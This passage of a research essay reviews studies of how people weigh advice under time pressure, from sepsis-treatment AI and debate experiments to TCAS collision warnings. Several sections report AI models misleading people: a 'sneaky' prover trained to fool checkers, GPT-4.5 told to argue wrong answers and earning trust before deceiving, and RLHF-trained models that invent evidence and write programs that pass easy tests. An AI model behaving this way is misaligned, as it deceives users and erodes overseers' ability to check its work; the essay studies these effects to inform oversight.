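Many urgent decisions, unlike diagnoses, have no agreed right answer. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied one such decision, how to treat sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 patient cases each and asked for hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the case, the doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the measurements that had influenced it most.

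The AI's advice alone shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors chose without advice. With an explanation, the shift was 85 millilitres an hour, and for the other drug the shift was the same with or without an explanation. Doctors spent 79 seconds on a case with the advice alone and 83 with the explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doctors' stated views of how useful the explanations were had no relation to how closely they followed the explained advice, so asking users is a poor way to find out whether explanations help.

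Several doctors said the listed measurements made no physiological sense to them. Nagendran and colleagues see a paradox in this. Doctors are likely to be persuaded by an explanation that fits what they already know, but the reason to use such a system is that it may detect patterns they don't know. The same difficulty arose when Thompson's chess table separated its king and rook.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same team, used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 intensive-care doctors looked while treating a mannequin in a simulated ward. A screen then showed an AI's recommendation, sometimes an unsafe one, beside four kinds of explanation. The doctors' eyes rested on the screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all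 of the extra looks went to the recommendation. Each explanation drew 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but with so few doctors, this difference could be due to chance.

The doctors apparently noticed that a dose was strange but did not use the explanations to find out why. That may have been sensible, since a doctor can judge a dose against the patient. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, found that experts can correct much bad advice. They gave 228 critical-care physicians six difficult decisions on which an AI often advised badly. Always following its recommendations would have produced the best treatment 31.8 per cent of the time. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3 per cent of the time, and those who received less prescriptive advice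 did so only 42.9 per cent of the time. The physicians could correct the AI because they knew about sepsis themselves, and a person whose adviser knows far more than they do has less knowledge to draw on.

### Testing the human window

Michie and Johnston would have expected most of these explanations to help little, because describing a program's output in friendlier terms does not make its reasoning understandable to people. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues tested this idea directly in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*. They used noughts and crosses, disguised as a game about claiming territory on islands so that participants could not rely on what they already knew.

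Participants had to find winning moves, and took a test before and after training. One group learned from examples alone, while another also saw explanations based on rules that a program had learned by playing. The researchers proposed that an explanation helps only if the rule is simple enough for a person to take in and applying it takes less mental work than calculating the move from scratch.

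Noughts and crosses shows why both conditions matter. The rule "make two threats at once" is short and saves the player from examining every reply. A rule for spotting the win one move earlier has to describe a threat, the forced reply, and then a position in which two threats are possible. A player trying to remember all this may do worse than one who just looks ahead.

The results fitted the theory. People who saw explanations that met both conditions did significantly better than people who learned alone, while explanations that did not meet them made people do significantly worse. The harmful rules were true, so a correct and complete explanation can leave a person worse off than no explanation. A duty to disclose a machine's reasoning does not account for this. The game is tiny, though, and the participants were learning a skill without time pressure, so the experiment cannot show where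 the window ends for a doctor or a pilot.

### Solutions that a weaker reader can check

If the problem is how machines write, developers could train them to write differently. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems with known answers. They trained a strong model to solve the problems and a much smaller one, the verifier, to judge whether the solutions were correct. In its "helpful" role, they rewarded the strong model for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that did so. After each round, they trained the verifier on both kinds of solution so that it would stop accepting errors that had fooled it before.

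The team then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution, enough time to read about 180 words. As the model's training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. But when the team trained a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to judge in that time.

The model trained to be checkable gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained purely for correct answers. Michie and Johnston had expected such a loss, and this experiment measured it, at least for school mathematics and the models of 2024. Checkable solutions are worth the lost accuracy only if readers use them to decide whether to accept the answer.

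More worryingly, people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on, so the method had also produced a model that was better at fooling hurried readers. Users therefore couldn't take a clear, well-ordered solution as proof that they were dealing with the helpful version, and would need some other assurance. The method also needs problems whose answers the developers already know, so they can't use it to train a model directly on questions like the best dose in sepsis.

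### Learning before the game

Another approach is to teach the person instead of changing the machine. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Schut and colleagues tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers searched these lists for patterns that distinguished positions in which it chose one plan over a weaker alternative.

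Most such patterns are useless for teaching, so the team kept only those that another program could learn from a few example positions and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. The team grouped the resulting puzzles by idea, without describing the ideas in words.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, attempted some chess puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for puzzles of the same kinds, and then attempted new ones. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often on the new puzzles than on the first ones, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

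The study had so few players and puzzles that the smaller gains could be luck, and without a comparison group, it is unclear how much came from practice alone. But the results do suggest that the human window can widen, as it did overnight for the young Leko. The grandmasters had prepared for months or years, and their lesson was untimed. Once they had learned an idea, they could presumably use it within a game's time limit.

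For emergencies, the equivalent would be to study a machine's strangest recommendations in advance and find out why they work. Air-defence crews or ships' officers could do this for the kinds of situation that simulators can reproduce. It would not prepare them for recommendations based on ideas that people have not yet identified, and a machine that keeps learning may keep making such recommendations.

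### Checking and persuasion

An explanation is evidence for the advice only if it is more convincing when the advice is right than when it is wrong. In the earlier example, the machine is right in 19 of its 23 disagreements with the officer, or about 83 per cent. Suppose it gives fluent explanations, which the officer finds convincing in 90 per cent of the cases where the machine is right and 80 per cent of those where it is wrong. A convincing explanation then raises the chance that the machine is right only to 84 per cent, and an unconvincing one lowers it to 70 per cent. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the officer should follow the machine either way, so reading the explanation takes time without changing the decision.

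Suppose the machine gives the officer a prediction to test, such as the depth that the sounder should show at the next buoy. The prediction holds in 90 per cent of cases where the machine's advice is right and 20 per cent of cases where it is wrong. A correct prediction raises the chance that the advice is right to 96 per cent, and a failed one lowers it to 37 per cent, which is low enough for the officer to overrule the machine.

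Most of the written explanations in these experiments argued for an answer from facts that the reader already had, and a model can usually do that for a wrong answer too. The solutions in the study by Kirchner and colleagues were easier to check, because a reader can redo a line of arithmetic and see whether it is wrong.

A deadline further strengthens the case for giving the officer a test rather than an argument. At 240 words a minute, a 100-word argument takes 25 seconds to read. "Port. Sounder should show 12 metres at the next buoy" takes less than three, and the officer can spend most of the remaining time looking at the sounder. With only ten seconds, the officer could not finish reading the argument, let alone find a flaw in it.

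The machine's choice of test also needs checking. If the water at the next buoy is 12 metres deep whichever side of the shoal is safe, the reading will match the machine's prediction but won't show which side is safe. An officer cannot easily work this out while approaching the shoal, which is another reason to choose the readings before the voyage.

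## Experiments with advisers who know more and may deceive

In most of the experiments so far, the adviser was trying to help. But a person in an emergency may face an adviser that knows far more than they do and wants them to fail. In 2023 a few amateur chess players tested this situation on themselves. Their game resembled the one Miller and colleagues had proposed with chess oracles, except that the advisers were people.

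### Two games of chess

*Deception Chess* (2023), by an organiser who writes as Zane, describes the first game. A weak player faces a computer program and gets advice from three stronger players in a shared chat. One adviser wants the player to win and the other two want the player to lose, but the player doesn't know which is which.

Zane put the strength of Alex, the first player, at very roughly 800 to 900 on the US rating scale, the program's at 1200 to 1300 and the advisers' at 1500 to 1600. A player rated 400 points below an opponent scores about one point in eleven games, so Alex would probably have lost without advice. The game had a three-hour limit and took about two and a half hours.

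Zane was the honest adviser, and Aphyer and Adam were the liars. Aphyer planned to give good advice until Alex trusted it, then betray him. Adam was bolder. On move 17 he suggested a pawn advance that became Alex's first big mistake, and nobody objected much because Zane had missed the program's best reply.

On move 21 Zane, the honest adviser, wanted to move the queen to the centre. Aphyer, a dishonest adviser, also thought this was the best move, so Aphyer made up a worry that the queen might get trapped there and hinted that Zane was plotting to help the opponent. Alex believed this and played a quieter move. Analysis by a chess program later showed that the opponent really could have trapped the queen, so Aphyer had accidentally kept Alex from playing a move that might have lost the game.

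Later Zane proposed a pawn sacrifice that would have led to an easily won ending. Alex refused because it looked too much like a trick. By then the program had made several blunders of its own, and Alex won anyway. Adam had already confessed, which left two candidates for the honest adviser, and Alex thought there was a 70 per cent chance that it was Aphyer.

Alex had concentrated on judging moves and made little effort to test the advisers. He played only moves that at least one of them had recommended, avoided positions that looked risky, and took agreement among all three as a strong sign that a move was good. This made sense because one of the three was certainly honest, so any move they all recommended had the honest adviser's support. He said the advisers often proposed moves he could recognise as good but would not have thought of.

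The second player, Max, was new to chess, and his three advisers were all rated about 1900 on Chess.com. He again had three hours. Early on he misread the notation his advisers used and played moves that none of them had intended. On move 17 Conor, the honest adviser, strongly urged him to exchange queens, but Max followed the two liars, Blake and Henri.

Five moves later Blake told Max to capture a rook in the corner with his knight. Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder. The group felt that time was running out, and Max took the rook at once. The program then captured his queen, and he was soon checkmated. The game ended with part of the three hours unused, so Max's worry about running out of time seems to have hurt him more than the time limit did.

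Afterwards Max said he was sure that Blake had been lying. He had thought there was only one liar, but when he heard that there were two, he correctly named Henri as the second, with 90 per cent confidence. Losing his queen on Blake's advice may have helped him identify them. But Max still lost, while Alex won despite misjudging his advisers. Identifying liars is little use after the decisive move, and a player who can tell good moves from bad may not need to do it.

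Judging moves gets harder as the gap in skill grows. Max's advisers could not usefully discuss more than a move or two ahead with him, so they argued from general principles, which a liar can cite as easily as an honest adviser. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues found a similar pattern when one language model oversees another. In all four games they tried, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen model grew stronger.

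A beginner, however, could have spotted Max's last mistake in a few seconds by asking what the opponent would capture next. The opponent's queen stood next to his own and could take it. Asking that question before every move might have saved him, whoever was advising him.

### Whether haste spoiled the test

Zane thought that the short time limit and the confusion about notation made the second game harder to interpret. One reader disagreed, arguing that confusion and haste were part of what the game should measure, because people who depend on advisers far above their level will often be confused and short of time. Another reader replied that a player who keeps misreading the notation would lose even with three honest advisers, and that nobody would give an important programming job to someone who had never written code. The first reader answered that preventing such errors is part of an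 adviser's job, and that it would also be worth knowing if fear of the liars kept the group from stopping to explain the notation.

The first reader is right about haste, which is the condition that matters for advice in an emergency. The second reader's objection points to a missing comparison. Max did not play a game with three honest advisers and the same clock, so nobody can tell how much of his defeat was due to lies.

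Two games are too few to settle much. The second differed from the first in the player, the advisers and the opposing program, so the skill gap is only one possible reason for the different result. Alex won partly because the opposing program collapsed. Aphyer had expected it to last longer, and thought that 15 more moves would quite likely have ruined Alex's position. Zane never organised a third game.

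In *AI debate*, a related exercise from the same year, readers judged written advice on single positions. A stronger player than most of them wrote the advice for two "AIs". In the first position, all three readers who gave a choice, one of them rated 2100, preferred the weaker move, though the host admitted that the two moves were close in strength and the explanations were poor.

In the second position, one AI recommended a move that left White about two pawns ahead, and the other recommended a blunder that left White about two pawns behind. A reader questioned both at length and bluffed that he would ignore them and choose between two other moves. He was then 75 per cent confident in the deceptive AI and chose the blunder. When he later went through the refutation with a chess program, he still could not see after six moves on each side why Black was winning. He had never asked the honest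 AI about that line, and the rules did not allow it to bring the line up unasked.

### AI advisers told to lie

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment in which language models gave the deceptive advice. Students answered 30 short two-choice questions about physics, probability and logic, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. The students knew only that their adviser might not always be correct and that the study involved some deception.

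In one version the adviser was right in all of the first four conversations, and in another it was wrong in all four. In the fifth conversation it always argued against the student's own answer. The table shows how often students ended up with the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. "Feedback" means that students learned the correct answer after each of the first four.

| Adviser's first four answers | Student unsure, feedback | Student unsure, no feedback | Student sure and right, feedback | Student sure and right, no feedback |
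|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Feedback protected students well against the adviser that was always wrong, but it also seems to have made them easier to deceive when the adviser had a good record. In the last two columns, the adviser argued for a wrong answer against students who were on average 95 per cent confident of the right one. After four correct answers, it talked two-thirds of the students who had received feedback out of the right answer, and 38 per cent of those who hadn't. The adviser acted like the enemy in Sobel's model, who gives accurate advice to earn trust before deceiving.

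Much of the adviser's influence came from the conversation itself. Students adopted the wrong answer 42 per cent of the time after a conversation, compared with 17 per cent when the adviser stated an answer without arguing for it. Students also could not tell lies from errors. Those who knew their adviser had always been wrong rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations.

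The five-minute limit cannot explain these results, because conversations in the first experiment lasted only 1.2 minutes on average. The students had little reason to try harder, since they took part for course credit. In another experiment, with feedback, Jones and colleagues found that people followed the language model's advice 83 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for advice from other participants. Chess games with human liars may therefore understate how persuasive a machine would be.

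### Learning to be convincing

A model may learn to mislead people without anyone telling it to. Companies commonly train language models by collecting people's ratings of the models' answers, building a second program that predicts those ratings, and training the models to score well with that program. If the raters miss some errors, this training can reward answers that merely look right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model answered a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Evaluators could read the story and had three minutes to choose between two possible answers. In the other task, the model wrote a short program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

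After training, evaluators approved the model's output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, though the output was correct only slightly more often. The table compares the evaluators' errors before and after training. In one of the two story rows, the ratings came from general chatbot use, and in the other they came from people judging answers to this kind of question.

| Task | Time allowed | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong output they accepted |
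|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general ratings | 3 minutes | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Stories, task-specific ratings | 3 minutes | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programs | 10 minutes | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

In the second row, evaluators did worse than chance. They had not reduced their effort, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

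The trained model defended wrong answers more consistently than the original model and backed them with plausible invented evidence, including statistics. Its programs were more tangled, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on tests, typically three to five simple ones. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of these tests, while the original model's usually failed the first.

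The programming result is partly a product of the design. There were too few human ratings of programs to learn from, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. In a trial run, evaluators had written only a few simple tests, and this reward matched the evaluators' verdicts better than actual correctness did. But it would naturally teach the model to pass easy tests. The story results do not have this weakness, because their reward came from real ratings.

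Wen and colleagues used small models that are now well out of date, and they did not vary the time, so the experiment does not measure how many of the errors people would have caught with an extra hour. When they trained a model on correctness instead of ratings, it improved at the task and misled people far less, so human ratings are the likely cause of the misleading answers. Nobody had asked the ratings-trained model to deceive, unlike the "sneaky" model of Kirchner and colleagues, which also fooled hurried readers. A method that detected deliberately planted sabotage almost perfectly did little better than chance on the ratings-trained model, so a search for hostile intent may miss an adviser that has only learned what people approve of.

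### People as judges of debates

Debate might help people who cannot find the flaws in an argument themselves, but its first tests with human judges were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words. Some also saw short quotations from the story, and others saw the quotations plus a human-written argument for each of two answers. The quotations improved accuracy, but the arguments did not improve it further.

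A shortage of time probably does not explain this result. In a trial run, time limits between 60 and 120 seconds made almost no difference, and in the main experiment people typically finished in under a minute. Another possible explanation was that the arguments did not respond to each other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals and allowed five minutes. Judges were right about 75 per cent of the time without arguments and 72 per cent with arguments and rebuttals, a difference that chance could explain.

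The next experiments succeeded after the researchers stopped judges from reading the story at all. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), most of the debaters came from a university debating team. They could reveal short passages, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate, and 74 per cent when they heard a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half of the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Its judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent with a single adviser, and 60 per cent when they saw only the question.

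Judges in the early experiments could look for evidence themselves. The later experiments hid the story, which made the debaters more valuable because judges depended on them for every sentence of it. A liar could not forge a marked quotation, and an honest opponent could quote the passage the liar had left out. The results therefore apply best where advisers hold records that a person can trust but has no time to search. They apply less well to chess, where the player already sees every piece and lacks only the skill to interpret the position.

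The debaters' skill also mattered. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the debater, debate was no better than a single adviser. In 46 per cent of the errors in debates between people, the honest side had missed an argument or evidence it could have used. Khan and colleagues, using models as judges, found that verdicts were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone adviser was.

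Most of these later studies limited words or rounds instead of minutes, so they provide little evidence about deadlines, but one finding hints at the effect a deadline might have. In a third of the wrong verdicts in the debates that Michael and colleagues studied, the judge had stopped after a single round or just after switching sides, before anyone could answer the judge's latest reasoning. A deadline would force more judges to stop at such moments.

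### The newest debates

More recent experiments hide no text from the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 in sessions of about 11 minutes. Accuracy rose from 63 to 70 per cent after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, but fell from 61 to 60 per cent after a session with one adviser, which was again wrong about half the time.

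In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and scientific topics that few people know well. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words, about two and a half minutes' reading in all. Judges improved from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate but did not improve with a single adviser.

That gain is less impressive than it looks. The researchers had recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, and the debate group started below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. If the debate had only confused everyone into guessing, the group's accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points. Its final accuracy, based on about 90 people, is also too close to 50 per cent to rule out luck.

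Confident judges were right more often, though. Of the judges who had read a debate, 61 per cent were right overall, compared with 74 per cent of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Someone with a safe default could keep to it unless a debate left them confident. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65 per cent accuracy, and letting the judges discuss the question afterwards did not improve it.

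All of these comparisons favour debate in one respect, because the lone adviser argues for the wrong answer about half the time, while most real advisers are right far more often. In Rahman and colleagues' single-adviser sessions, people ended up right about 84 per cent of the time when the adviser was right and 37 per cent when it was wrong. If people responded in the same way to a better adviser, they would have done better than with debate as long as that adviser was right more than about 70 per cent of the time. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), no known published test had shown any such method giving human judges an advantage over simply consulting a modern model that was free to choose its answer.

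When an adviser may be hostile, the 37 per cent matters more than the average, because it can save its wrong answer for the most important case. Debate offers some protection against this, provided the second machine does not share the first one's aim.

### Four conditions nobody has combined

No experiment has yet combined real stakes, a large gap in skill, a hard deadline and a hidden motive. Max's game had the skill gap and the deadline, but he knew that someone would lie to him, and only a game was at stake. The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues had strict time limits and no warning of deception, but their adviser was a weak model trained only to win approval. The debates used capable models but had no meaningful deadline.

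The warning probably matters a great deal, because people who know that two in three advisers are liars will examine every suggestion, while a doctor or an officer who has used a system for a year will expect it to be honest. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), the researchers hid the change of motive. Participants thought they were testing how useful a chatbot was for computer security. After it gave them good advice on three tasks, the researchers replaced it with one that gave wrong advice on the last two. However, three tasks is a short track record, and the participants had no real system to protect.

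Researchers cannot let an adviser lie to doctors about real patients, so the stakes will probably stay artificial, but a simulator could reproduce the other conditions. Ship's officers could sail 50 simulated passages with a machine that was nearly always right. On a later passage, at night and with a minute to decide, the machine would deliberately name the wrong side of a shoal. Other officers would have to sail the same passage with an honest machine. If both groups rejected the advice, they would have learned only to distrust the machine, whether or not it was lying.

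## Pilots and collision warnings

Airline pilots face part of that simulated situation on real flights. When a collision warning from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells them to climb or descend, they must start within five seconds, whether or not they can see why. They have no reason to think TCAS was designed to mislead them, and radar records show how often they follow its advice.

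### How the warning works

TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to estimate how soon and how closely another aircraft will pass. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), guidance from the airlines' trade association and Europe's air-traffic organisation, describes two levels of alert. In the first, a voice announces "Traffic, traffic" so that the pilots look out and get ready. The second is a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb" or "Level off, level off". It usually comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, and never calls for a turn. If both aircraft carry the system, the two units exchange messages to make their advisories compatible, for example by sending one aircraft up and the other down. Each unit recalculates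 every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse its advice.

A climb advisory normally requires a climb rate of 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, expects pilots to respond within five seconds and then accelerate at a quarter of gravity, which brings a level aircraft to that rate in about three seconds. If the advisory comes 15 seconds before the closest approach, the aircraft will have climbed about 210 feet by then if the pilot responds in five seconds, but about 85 feet if the pilot takes ten.

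An advisory also overrides an air traffic controller's instruction. The controller may not know about the advisory until the pilot reports it, and could meanwhile send one aircraft the same way TCAS is sending the other. After that report, the controller must stop directing the aircraft until the conflict is over. Pilots must also follow the advisory over what they see, because the aircraft in view may not be the one that triggered it. Only a few warnings, such as stall or ground proximity warnings, take priority over an advisory, and pilots may refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft. These priorities are set in advance, so nobody has to decide within five seconds whom to believe.

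### The collision at Überlingen

The strict rule stems from a collision on the night of 1 July 2002. A Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo jet with two pilots were both at 36,000 feet, on crossing paths over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. About seven seconds later, the Tupolev's crew received a TCAS advisory to climb, and the Boeing's crew received one to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated the instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided about 36 seconds after the advisories, killing all 71 people on board.

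| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs | They separate | They separate |
| Tupolev follows the controller and descends | They collide | They probably separate |

The crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had followed the same source of advice, whichever it was. German investigators found that the rules on TCAS at the time were incomplete and partly contradictory. The ship's officer in the earlier calculation had to consider only how often one machine was right, but a pilot deciding whether to follow TCAS must also consider what the other pilot will do. A strict rule to follow TCAS makes the other pilot's response predictable.

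EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) explains that TCAS also had a weakness. Version 7.0, which both aircraft carried, did not reverse an advisory while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude, which could happen when one crew followed a controller instead of TCAS. Version 7.1 detects when an aircraft is not complying and can reverse the other aircraft's advisory if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain.

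The rule did not end such cases. *TCAS RA Not Followed*, in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, describes one from June 2011. A controller's error put a German Wings airliner and a Hahn Air business jet on conflicting paths over Switzerland. The business jet's crew, both experienced management pilots, followed the controller's clearance to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb. The aircraft passed 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally from each other, and neither crew saw the other aircraft.

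### What radar shows

Transponders send ground radar a message about each advisory, so researchers can compare the instruction with what the aircraft did next. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. They found 1,373 advisories in over nine million flight hours, or about one every 6,567 hours. Eight seconds after an advisory, they classed 38 per cent of responses as followed, 24 per cent as not followed, 34 per cent as opposite and 4 per cent as excessive. After twelve seconds, they classed 55 per cent as followed.

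The 34 per cent figure caused alarm, and *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from IFALPA and IFATCA, the international federations of pilots and controllers, repeated it to their members. But the figure depended heavily on how responses were scored. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when its pilot hears "Level off, level off". The pilot takes the permitted five seconds, then reduces the climb at exactly the standard rate. After eight seconds the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet a minute. The scoring compared this speed with the final target and counted any climb above 500 feet a minute as opposite, the worst category, even though the pilot had responded correctly.

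Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, removed duplicates and added a second scoring method, Method B, alongside the original, now called Method A. The revised data contain 1,256 first advisories, of which 1,176 lasted at least eight seconds. Including later changes to those advisories, the total is 1,503. Method B calculates the vertical speed the pilot could have reached with five seconds to respond and the standard acceleration, and allows 300 feet a minute for radar error. It counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed changed in the wrong direction.

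| Response | Method A, 8 seconds | Method A, 12 seconds | Method B, 8 seconds | Method B, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| None | (counted as too weak or opposite) | (same) | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

Method B is the better guide to what pilots did. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method A counts too many opposite responses, though they say that only recordings from the aircraft could confirm this. IATA now recommends Method B to airlines. Method B may slightly overstate how well pilots responded, because radar can pick up an advisory up to three seconds late, so some pilots had 11 seconds to respond instead of eight. Even so, pilots fell short of or exceeded the standard response in almost half of the cases.

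Pilots followed advisories to level off most often, between 62 and 69 per cent of the time. For advisories to climb or descend, the figures were about 30 and 34 per cent. Compliance was lowest when an aircraft was flying level and the pilot had to start a climb or descent. In 38 such cases, two pilots followed the advisory and 24 did not respond at all.

Slow reactions cannot explain most of these failures to respond. Eight seconds after an advisory to climb or descend, 63 pilots had made no measurable response. In 41 of these cases the advisory was still in force four seconds later, and only one of those pilots had begun to move in the right direction. The other 40 had presumably missed the advisory, misunderstood it or decided not to follow it, but radar data cannot show which.

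Ignoring an advisory seems to have left aircraft closer together. In encounters where the aircraft passed within a nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, their vertical separation averaged about 460 feet when pilots followed an advisory to climb or descend and about 280 feet when pilots did not respond. In one encounter without a response, it was 24 feet. But pilots followed the advisory in only seven of these encounters and did not respond in 26, and the researchers did not estimate how close each pair would have come without TCAS.

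### What pilots report

EUROCONTROL and IATA had earlier surveyed pilots, and 3,800 replied. According to SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*, about 36 per cent had received an advisory in the previous five years, and about 15 per cent of those pilots had failed to follow one. The survey estimated that pilots did not follow about 11 per cent of advisories. EUROCONTROL's infographic *TCAS RA Not Followed* gives that figure as 15 per cent, which is the share of pilots, not of advisories.

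That is far below the 45 per cent that Method B would suggest. Much of the gap comes from what counts as following an advisory. Blajev and Drozdowski, in *TCAS RA not followed*, break down what pilots said they did instead. In 46 per cent of cases they did not manoeuvre, in 35 per cent they did too little, in 13 per cent too much, and in 6 per cent the opposite. Applying these shares to the 11 per cent means that pilots ignored or opposed about 6 per cent of all advisories and responded too weakly to about 4 per cent. The radar figures are 10 and 31 per cent, so the two sources are fairly close on ignored or opposed advisories but far apart on weak responses. A pilot who climbs at 900 feet a minute instead of 1,500 may well remember following the advisory.

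The two studies also covered different flights. In the survey, 46 per cent of the advisories that pilots did not follow came below 3,000 feet, where many of the pilots could see the other aircraft. In the radar study, only about 3 per cent of the advisories requiring a change of vertical speed came below roughly that height. The survey relied on volunteers and on memories up to five years old, and some pilots may never have realised that they responded badly. Radar records avoid those problems but do not show why pilots responded as they did.

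Earlier estimates varied even more. EUROCONTROL's 2017 study cites an analysis of European data that put the share at 1 per cent, based on a keyword search of a database. Data from 2011 gave 35 per cent, made up of 21 per cent with the wrong vertical speed, 11 per cent with no reaction and 3 per cent in the opposite direction. The 3 per cent figure also suggests that Method A's 34 per cent resulted mostly from its scoring.

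### Looking out of the window

In 45 per cent of the survey's cases, pilots did not follow the advisory because they had seen the other aircraft or were already avoiding it. In another 15 per cent, they said the advisory ended before they could respond, and in 11 per cent they said they were too close to the ground. They said they did not trust TCAS in only 5 per cent of cases. SKYbrary accepts short advisories and being too close to the ground as valid reasons for not following an advisory, but it does not accept having seen the other aircraft.

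A pilot who looks out has information that TCAS lacks, and TCAS does not take account of the controller's clearances or the pilot's plans. Many advisories to level off come when two aircraft are climbing and descending quickly towards assigned heights 1,000 feet apart, where both crews intend to level off. Lange would let a user overrule a system for independent reasons that it plausibly did not take into account, and these seem to qualify. Guidance quoted in a pilots' forum thread, *Crew ignored TCAS RA*, allowed crews to decline an advisory if they had definitely seen the aircraft that caused it, but warned that they might have the wrong aircraft and that the other crew might be responding to an advisory of their own.

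In November 2011 a controller who had trouble reading altitude labels on a radar display cleared a Finnair Boeing to descend towards another airliner. The Finnair crew did not respond to a TCAS advisory to climb and kept descending. They reported keeping the other aircraft in sight throughout, and may have judged the distance well. The other crew had correctly started to descend, but Finnair's continued descent made this unsafe, and TCAS had to change their advisory to a climb.

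Pilots also have reason to follow the advisory because a collision is far worse than an unnecessary manoeuvre. Suppose a collision is a million times as bad as the disturbance and paperwork an unnecessary manoeuvre causes. Overriding the advisory is then worthwhile only if it adds less than one in a million to the chance of a collision. If a pilot misjudges what they see once in 1,000 times, overriding is the worse choice unless fewer than one in 1,000 of those misjudgements would end in a collision. Pilots who override at cruising height are therefore probably making a mistake, even though nearly all of them will land safely. Near the ground, where the manoeuvre itself can be dangerous, refusing may be right.

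Pilots are unlikely to learn this from experience. At a rate of one advisory per 6,567 hours, pilots who fly 800 hours a year get one about every eight years, and a safe outcome makes whatever they did seem right.

Some correct advisories also look wrong. EUROCONTROL's 2017 study lists a crew who ignored an advisory to descend because the other aircraft was below them and climbing. Suppose the other aircraft is 300 feet below and climbing at 3,000 feet a minute, 25 seconds before the two pass. If nobody reacts, it will be 950 feet above when they pass. Descending widens that gap and climbing narrows it. A pilot who sees only an aircraft coming up from below has the same difficulty as the masters who faced Thompson's chess table, with much less time to think.

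### Advice from a table

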